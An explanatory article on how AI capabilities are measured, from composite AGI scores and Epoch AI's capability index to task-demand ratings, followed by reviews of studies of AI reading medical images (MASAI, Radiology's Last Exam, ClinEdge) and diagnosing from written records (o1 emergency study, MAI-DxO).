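In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published by AI Frontiers, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, compares the vision of the previous generation of models to that of a person who sees an image for a fraction of a second before answering questions about it. That person could recognise objects and describe the scene, but would not have time to count things or rotate them mentally. Khoja considers current models better, though still weak at visual reasoning. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, they were below the human average but improving rapidly.

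### Weights and averages

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from outside AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not adjust its structure to favor a particular verdict. But they still had many choices to make. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists how to adapt human tests to machines, what weights to use, how to treat different kinds of input and memory, and how to combine the scores. It also notes that their definition doesn't settle whether a model must act on its own initiative or may wait for a prompt.

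The total depends somewhat on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 per cent, and if it were left out, the total would rise to 63. Doubling visual processing instead would give 55. Equal weights are simple and favour breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but the theory doesn't require them. They can't suit every user, since someone who wants a system to read photographs needs visual processing far more than general knowledge.

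Averaging is a bigger problem, because it lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Full marks in mathematics offset a zero in memory, although skill in mathematics doesn't help a model remember what a patient told it last week. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that takes coherence between the abilities into account. A simple way to penalise imbalance is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. If that score were 1 out of 10, the geometric mean would rise to about 49 per cent, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 58. A missing ability therefore has little effect on the ordinary average, while the geometric mean can depend almost entirely on how examiners score the weakest ability. Reporting the ten scores separately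 avoids both problems.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities to two components and assigns visual and auditory processing to neither, so its summary of a model leaves out perception. It still takes its scores from Hendrycks and colleagues' table. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the definition's website also gave only the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

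### One number for many benchmarks

Profiles would be unnecessary if models that were good at one thing were equally good at everything else. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows how far a single number can go. It combines many benchmarks by estimating a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

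Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with 160 should score 88 per cent. On a second benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 170, the same two models should score 2 and 12 per cent. Epoch AI adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

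Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These rates come from lines fitted to 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively. This is good evidence that overall progress accelerated, but it can't show which abilities caused the acceleration, because the index gives each model only one number. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics, code and written questions, the index will mainly reflect reasoning.

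The formula also hides a weakness that all models share. Suppose the second benchmark in the example is a counting test and every model does badly on it. The calculation gives the test a high difficulty rating but doesn't show that the models have poor vision.

The index also hides the weaknesses of particular models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have almost the same index, at 153.1 and 153.3, but Gemini scored about 15 points higher on BabyVision. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also close, at 155.0 and 156.5, with overlapping 90 per cent confidence intervals. But GPT-5.4 scored about 42 points higher on ClockBench, so the index would be almost no help to a buyer who needs a model to read dials.

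### Correlation between models and gaps within them

Psychologists faced the same question about people much earlier. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists usually study this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests. The version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The theory behind the ten-part profile therefore also allows for general intelligence.

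In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores better than one. The models are now old, and because the tasks used only text, the result doesn't show whether perception would form a separate factor.

Even a very strong general factor would not mean that a model sees as well as it reasons. Consider three invented models.

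| Model | Mathematics | Counting objects | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Y | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Z | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The correlation between the counting and mathematics tests is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. But each model is far worse at counting than at mathematics, and the gap is larger in the better models. Correlation measures whether models keep the same order and relative spacing on both tests. The calculation first subtracts each test's average, which removes the average gap between the tests. In the same way, faster runners may also be faster swimmers, even though they all run faster than they swim.

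The choice of models also affects the correlation. Epoch AI's list runs from a small model of April 2023 with an index of 54 to Claude Fable 5 with 162. Across such a range, almost any two tests will correlate strongly, because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. The correlation can be much weaker among the few leading models that a user would choose between, as the clock scores suggest. Correlations were also weak among Han and colleagues' experimental models. The two groups of tests meant to measure perception had only 14 per cent of their variation in common (the square of their correlation), and the two meant to measure reasoning had only 11 per cent.

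### Rating the demands of each task

Tasks differ in what they require, so a user needs a profile of the task as well as the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, which rates both language models and tasks.

The method starts with written rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand, such as a kind of reasoning or knowledge. Language models use them to rate questions from public benchmarks. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains, the ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly, and they put questions from very different benchmarks on the same scales. They can also show that a benchmark is misnamed. A supposed reasoning test mostly measures knowledge if its questions have high ratings for knowledge and low ones for reasoning.

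Researchers then run a model on the rated questions and measure how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time can serve as its ability on that scale, much as METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in medical knowledge but only level 2 in logical reasoning. It will probably answer a question about the side effects of a rare drug, which requires level 3 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, but fail to work out a safe schedule for five common drugs that interact, which requires level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. A forecast based only on the model's overall accuracy would be the same for both questions.

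To make such forecasts automatically, the researchers train a second program, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and the model's past successes and failures. The assessor estimates the model's chance of success before it answers. *General Scales* reports that assessors using the ratings predict success on individual questions better than assessors that use a numerical summary of the question's wording or a fine-tuned language model. The advantage is greatest on tasks and benchmarks the assessor was not trained on, which matter most to a user with a new problem.

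Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a predictor. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, a predictor that always forecasts success will be right 90 per cent of the time without identifying a single failure. A useful predictor has to assign lower probabilities of success to the questions the model fails, and its probabilities have to roughly match how often the model succeeds.

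The OECD used a similar approach for one of its nine scales, metacognition and critical thinking. Its experts estimated the demands of each question in three benchmarks and compared those demands with the performance of language models. For vision, they rated whole applications instead.

Extending the method to images would require new scales, such as the size of the relevant object, its contrast with the background, and how many similar objects overlap it. It would probably also require human raters. A language model can judge how much medical knowledge a written question requires, but a vision-language model that can't count overlapping cups is a poor judge of how hard they are to count.

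## Studies of AI reading medical images

Medical images allow a stricter test than most visual benchmarks, because a biopsy, an operation or the later course of an illness can show whether a reading was right. Most studies report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Narrow systems and general-purpose models perform so differently on these tests that an average of their results would not describe either group accurately.

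### Early narrow systems

In 2016 Google researchers reported that a network trained on about 128,000 photographs of the retina could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye from diabetes, about as accurately as ophthalmologists. In 2020 Google Health reported that a mammography network raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than radiologists had on archived images from Britain and the United States. Both studies used stored images, so neither showed how the software would work in a clinic. A trial of another retinopathy system did. It screened 900 people with diabetes without a specialist checking the images on the spot, and reached a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

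Tests on stored images can make software look better than it is in practice. The European guidance *ESR Essentials* mentions a mammography system that, reading alone, outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists across nine datasets. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of routine screening mammograms, the two performed about equally well. Test collections usually contain far more cancers than routine screening does, and radiologists taking part in a test know that their answers will not affect any patient's care.

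### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for a narrow system comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, in which radiologists used AI while screening real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the usual-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

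The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that Transpara sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The radiologists could also use the software's findings when making their decisions.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the detection rates from Sánchez and the number of readings from an earlier paper by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues.

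| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If the software had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, the rate of interval cancers would probably have risen. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its standard, but it didn't establish that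 AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused illness, and sensitivity rises in either case. The AI group had 68 cancers in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

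The reduction in radiologists' work is clearer. They made 44 per cent fewer readings, about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, with no increase in false alarms per healthy woman. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI measured only what radiologists and the software achieve together. ScreenTrustCAD, a smaller Swedish study, also tested the software alone by comparing several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

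AI has also been linked to higher cancer detection in routine screening programmes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of about 463,000 women, in which screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the radiologists, the women or the years could explain part of the gain.

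Narrow systems also help doctors read video. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. In one trial, doctors using the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. In the other, the rates were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent. Many of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

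### Why accuracy can fall at a new hospital

A narrow system learns from images that particular scanners took of particular patients, and it may do worse on images from other scanners or patients. Its results depend on whether it gives higher scores to images that show the disease than to those that don't, and on the threshold someone chooses above which a score counts as positive.

Researchers measure how well a model separates images with a disease from images without it using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose that at one hospital three patients with fluid in the lungs score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three ill patients.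 At a second hospital, a different scanner setting halves every score. The AUC is still 1 because the order hasn't changed, but the highest score is now 0.35, so the same threshold catches none of the ill patients.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), researchers set thresholds for two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and then tested the networks on CheXpert, a collection from elsewhere. One network's sensitivity for pulmonary oedema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4 to 0.8 per cent, although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9 to 13.6 per cent. By contrast, the second network's sensitivity for collapsed areas of lung rose from 49.5 to 70 per cent. On a third collection, the average AUC was higher than on the NIH images, probably because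 that collection had more reliable labels.

A hospital that checks for this kind of failure can often fix it by choosing a new threshold on a sample of its own images. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a milder case in a Thai chest X-ray system. On 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals, the system's average AUC was 0.970, down only slightly from 0.994. Its average sensitivity at the original threshold was 82 per cent. For collapsed areas of lung, sensitivity was 67 per cent, although that figure comes from only 118 positive cases.

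Changing the threshold can't help when a model's scores rank the images in the wrong order. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) tested five network designs for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Their average AUC was 0.913 on images from their training source and 0.702 on images from other sources. All five designs did worse on other sources, and the worst combination had an AUC of 0.506, which is close to random guessing.

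Differences in equipment and patients can both contribute to a model's weaker performance on outside data. In *ViT-radiomics fusion for lymph node classification in ultrasound images*, a model reached an AUC of only 0.73 at a second centre, which had poorer images, more cases of lymphoma and many scans from a manufacturer absent from the training data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* examined six models and found that all did somewhat worse on outside data. In one case, a fracture classifier trained on younger patients raised many more false alarms in older ones.

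The labelled-data explanation predicts these losses, and they limit what a hospital can infer from MASAI. The trial is strong evidence about Transpara in Swedish screening, but weaker evidence about Transpara with other scanners or about competing products.

### Radiology's Last Exam

No comparable trial has tested general-purpose models, and most of what researchers know about how they read scans comes from benchmarks. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Two experienced radiologists chose cases with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Readers received no medical history and had to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

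Four radiologists averaged 83 per cent and four trainees 45 per cent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30 per cent. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high made no real difference to its score, which went from 25 to 26 per cent, although it took six times as long. This fits the idea that longer reasoning can't recover something a model has failed to detect in the image.

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning. In one case, the lower end of a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 made two errors of perception. It missed the ballooning and reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and it diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case it made an error of interpretation. It noticed that a collarbone was raised but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a separation of the joint between the collarbone and shoulder blade.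 In a third case it described overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal.

Newer models do much better. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., November 2025) tested Google's new model on the same 50 cases.

| Reader | Score on the 50 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming interface, average of three runs | 57% |
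| Gemini 3 Pro, web interface | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

It is uncertain whether Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees, because the original paper's figures for the trainees are inconsistent. The paper also gives their scores by type of scan: 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays. No average of these could be as low as the reported 45 per cent, and weighting them by the number of cases gives 56. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro at best matched the trainees. Its improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't depend on the trainees' score, and is large for a gap of a few months.

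A second version of the test has 200 cases and also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. For example, a model that answered every case with high confidence and got 120 right and 80 wrong would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in 60 of those 80 cases, it would have scored 1,000 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

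Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists, so much of the gap in points comes from confident wrong answers. The confidence of several leading models would be of little use to a doctor deciding which readings to check.

### ClinEdge

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems 32 cases from real practice, most of them orthopaedic. The systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Microsoft Copilot, all in the versions the public uses. Thirty cases came with X-rays or other scans, one with a photograph and one with text only. Doctors selected each case because it contained something they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook or an implant whose type determines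 the next operation. A system that relies on pattern matching gives the answer that usually goes with a similar picture or story.

In 21 cases the systems answered in their own words, and an answer passed if a doctor acting on it could have given acceptable care. The other 11 were multiple-choice, and a system had to pick the right option and also read the image correctly. The researchers judged the answers against what had happened to the patient, such as what surgeons found during surgery.

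The seven systems each answered 32 cases, and 47 of the 224 answers (21 per cent) passed. Individual systems passed between 5 and 8 cases, and these differences are too small to rank them. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and only one case was passed by all seven.

Many failures began when a system found one abnormality and missed others. On an X-ray with a broken thigh bone and a broken kneecap, only two systems identified both. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture, so every treatment plan was based on an incomplete list of injuries. Sharma and colleagues suspect that current training rewards models for finding something but not for accounting for the whole image, though they didn't test this. They propose measuring what share of the findings in an image a system reports. A narrow classifier is less prone to this error because it calculates a separate score for every finding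 on its list, but it can't report anything that isn't on the list.

The systems also relied too heavily on the patient's story. In one case, the researchers wrote a history that conflicted with the X-ray. All seven systems picked the right option, but three failed because they had read the image to fit the false history or had not analysed it independently. The text-only case described something that sounded alarming but included a harmless explanation for it. Six systems still recommended tests for serious disease.

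In one published case, a 73-year-old woman had pain and swelling after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. From the same X-ray, most systems diagnosed a fracture next to the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, which the graders considered unnecessary. In the cases they failed, the systems never expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer.

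The form of the question also affected the results. The researchers gave the seven systems six of the cases as both free-answer and multiple-choice questions. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one form and failed the other. All seven passed the free-answer version of a case about spinal wear in the neck, but only one passed the multiple-choice version. A free answer can mention several reasonable treatments, while a multiple-choice question requires the system to choose one.

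### Whether a second system is a second opinion

Sharma and colleagues argue that consulting a second company's system gives little protection, because the systems tend to fail on the same cases. Any two systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 66.8 per cent expected if their failures were independent. All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, whereas seven independent systems with a failure rate of 79 per cent would all fail about 6 (0.79⁷, or 19 per cent).

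That calculation treats every case as equally difficult. If some cases are hard for anyone, seven doctors working independently would also tend to fail the same ones. Giving the cases to doctors could test this, but no physicians took the test. Sharma and colleagues say a surgical trainee should be able to handle this material, and they plan to include a physician group in the next version.

The wrong answers are better evidence that the systems tend to make the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most systems chose the same wrong option. This is partly a product of the design, because the researchers took several of the wrong options from answers that systems had given in the free-response cases, and those options were likely to attract the same systems again. The design doesn't explain as well why all seven systems overlooked the same hip fracture. Users should at least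 not treat agreement between chatbots as confirmation, though the study can't show how much less independent chatbots are than two doctors.

The cases were also unusually hard, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the results as everyday error rates. The surgeon who chose the cases and wrote the questions did the first round of grading himself, although 19 other physicians then reviewed every grade. One of the three authors works for FutrBridge, the company whose address appears on the paper, and the authors may sell evaluations on the 28 unpublished cases to AI developers. They have no financial ties to the companies whose systems they tested, but developers are more likely to buy a test that current systems fail.

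### Examination questions and ordinary images

Since both benchmarks use hard cases, general-purpose models might still do well on ordinary ones. Most of the favourable results come from examinations. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among eight models and that accuracy had risen considerably since 2024. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which o1 scored 59 per cent on a radiology society's "Case of the Day" questions, which was not significantly different from the score of expert radiologists. Exam questions often include a history or answer options that help, and tests with the images removed have shown that models can answer many questions from the wording alone.

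Sharma and colleagues cite two studies of bone X-rays in which consumer chatbots detected fractures far less often than clinicians did. Fractures are among the most common findings in emergency departments, so the models' problems aren't limited to rare diseases.

*ABRA* (2026) helps to locate the weakness. It tests models as agents that operate a radiology viewer, open scans and submit results. The models either receive the findings and only have to handle them correctly, or have to find them in the images themselves. Tasks include marking abnormalities and assigning a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious a breast image looks. A score of 1 is perfect.

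| Model | Marking, findings given | Marking, unaided | BI-RADS, findings given | BI-RADS, unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Three of the four models made almost no errors when given the findings and failed mainly when they had to identify them in the images. Gemini 3 Pro also lost many points when given the findings, so not all of its errors were visual. The unaided BI-RADS scores were higher than most of the marking scores, perhaps because it is much easier to guess one of a few categories than the location of a lesion. The marking results resemble GPT-5's on the VisRes puzzles, where providing a correct description removed most of the errors on the simpler problems.

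### Medical foundation models

Medical foundation models fall between narrow systems and chatbots. Developers train them on many kinds of medical images and text so that one model can describe scans, answer questions and draft reports. According to The Decoder, models with medical training did worse than the leading general-purpose models in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam. They tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, with medium or high confidence.

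Developers' tests of their own models are hard to use as counterevidence. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a radiology model on RadBench, a set of 105 X-ray cases with 497 questions that the model's developer wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 received the lowest score for findings and diagnosis, 31.9 per cent, but the report acknowledges that this may be because its answers didn't follow the usual format of a radiology report. If so, the benchmark favours models trained to use that format.

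*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an audit by researchers in Hyderabad of heatmaps, which show the areas of a chest X-ray that a model attended to. The researchers compared the heatmaps of four models with areas that radiologists had outlined. On typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than a fixed template showing where each disease usually appears. The models may still have used the image in these cases, since a template does well when the disease is in its usual place. Unusual cases are more informative. In those, two medical models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, located the abnormality from the image, but the other two models, both versions of LLaVA, did not.

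### Which systems read clinical images well

Results from narrow systems support the claim that AI reads clinical data well, at least for well-defined tasks such as finding cancers on screening mammograms, and where the hospital has checked the software on its own patients. General-purpose models don't yet support the claim, because although the best results come close to radiologists' accuracy on one hard test, the models miss common findings and give wrong answers confidently. No study here ran a narrow system and a chatbot on the same images, so the comparison is indirect, but a model that marks few abnormalities correctly seems unlikely to be able to do what Transpara does.

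The original expectation was about speed of improvement as well as skill, and the ranking of the two classes reverses on speed. MASAI measured how well one product performed in 2021 and 2022, so it doesn't show how fast such products are improving. Google's general-purpose models went from 29 to at least 51 per cent on the same 50 cases within a few months.

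## Studies of AI diagnosing from written records

Most of the models in ABRA made few errors once they received the findings from a scan. A patient's written record also supplies findings, so a model reading it does not have to detect them itself. The record might include a swollen left calf noted by a nurse, a heart rate of 118 from a monitor and a clot in the lung that a radiologist found on a CT scan. A model that works out the diagnosis and the next step from this record shows medical knowledge and reasoning, but its success is no evidence that it could have found the clot on the scan.

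### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 with two physicians on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the method in more detail. The researchers drew a random sample from the people whom the department admitted to general medicine or intensive care during a two-week period. They tested three stages of each visit:

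1. At triage, a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient. The record contains the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, as well as the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency doctor's examination, the record contains the patient's history, the examination findings, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's written reasoning.
3. On admission to a ward or intensive care, it contains the admitting doctor's history, examination, assessment and plan.

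At each stage, o1 and the two internal medicine physicians received the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians had already determined the true diagnosis from the complete record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists, which the researchers had put into a uniform format to hide who wrote them. The graders could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

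| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The triage scores correspond to 51 of the 76 patients for o1, 42 for the first physician and 38 for the second. Treating each score as a simple proportion gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 56 to 77 per cent, 44 to 66 per cent and 39 to 61 per cent. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because o1 and the physicians diagnosed the same patients. The researchers' regression found significant differences at the first two stages. At admission, o1 was ahead of the better physician by only two patients.

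KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. Working from text, the model suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the decline, and this turned out to be right.

The shrinking lead has at least two possible explanations. allenlimd argues in a critical letter, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the model's advantage is concentrated where information is sparse and fades as the workup proceeds. But the admission record also included another doctor's assessment, so a reader could score well by adopting that doctor's diagnosis. Even the triage record included the nurse's guess. Repeating the test without the assessment and the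 guess would show how much of each score came from the findings themselves.

The study did not test decisions made at the bedside. Gustavo Carneiro, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the task was to offer a second opinion from text. In the same article, Wei Xing pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

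### Long lists and old comparisons

The paper's five other experiments tested o1-preview on written cases and mostly took the doctors' scores from earlier studies. The most quoted result comes from five cases about managing a patient, where the model's median score was 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for doctors using their usual resources.

allenlimd objects that the marking scheme for these cases rewards long answers. One question awards 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. In a separate experiment, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". A doctor who orders four well-chosen tests can't collect as many points as a model that lists everything.

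This objection seems right for the management cases, so the 55-point gap is a poor measure of the difference in reasoning. It applies less to the emergency results, where nobody could list more than five diagnoses, though a doctor who listed only two still had fewer chances to be right.

The model also had no significant advantage at naming diagnoses too dangerous to miss, or on six older diagnostic cases. On the six cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 20 points above doctors with their usual resources, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41 points, which is too wide to show whether the model had an advantage.

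Memorised answers probably explain little of o1-preview's success. On 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its answers included the correct diagnosis for 79.8 per cent of those published before its training data ended and 73.5 per cent of those published later, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How MAI-DxO gathers information

A doctor has to build up a patient's record by deciding what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's difficult cases into a test of this process. The Microsoft researchers also built a system to carry it out, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO).

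Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At every turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what a doctor would learn from each question or test. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers set the cost of each visit at $300 and take test prices from a US health system's 2023 list.

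MAI-DxO prompts a single language model to write the contributions of a panel with five roles:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- One chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- One proposes cheaper alternatives and rejects expensive tests that would reveal little.
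- One checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a round of debate, the panel agrees on its next action. In some versions, it can also see the estimated cost of the tests and cancel them.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal showed signs of intoxication. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of 3,431 dollars. With the panel, the same model considered in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any test, and the gatekeeper replied that the patient had drunk some. A blood test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the total cost was 795 dollars.

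Invented probabilities show why the question was worth asking first. Suppose the panel gives sanitiser a 20 per cent chance of being the cause. Suppose also that 70 per cent of patients who had drunk it would admit it, and 1 per cent of the others would say yes by mistake. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.95

and a no lowers it to about 7 per cent. Either answer changes the picture considerably and costs almost nothing.

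### Results and the doctors' conditions

Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, with 325 emergency cases added. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main scores from it.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Outside help for physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published cases, 2025 version | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on budget | 19.9% | None |
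| Published cases, 2026 version | 83.2% | 36.1% | Reference materials |
| Emergency cases, 2026 version | 80.3% | 46.8% | Reference materials |

The doctors in the 2025 study faced difficult conditions. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they worked alone through a text chat. They couldn't use search engines, medical websites or language models, because the published answers were online. They averaged 12 minutes per case, and the best of them scored 41 per cent. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists would normally refer many such patients to a specialist.

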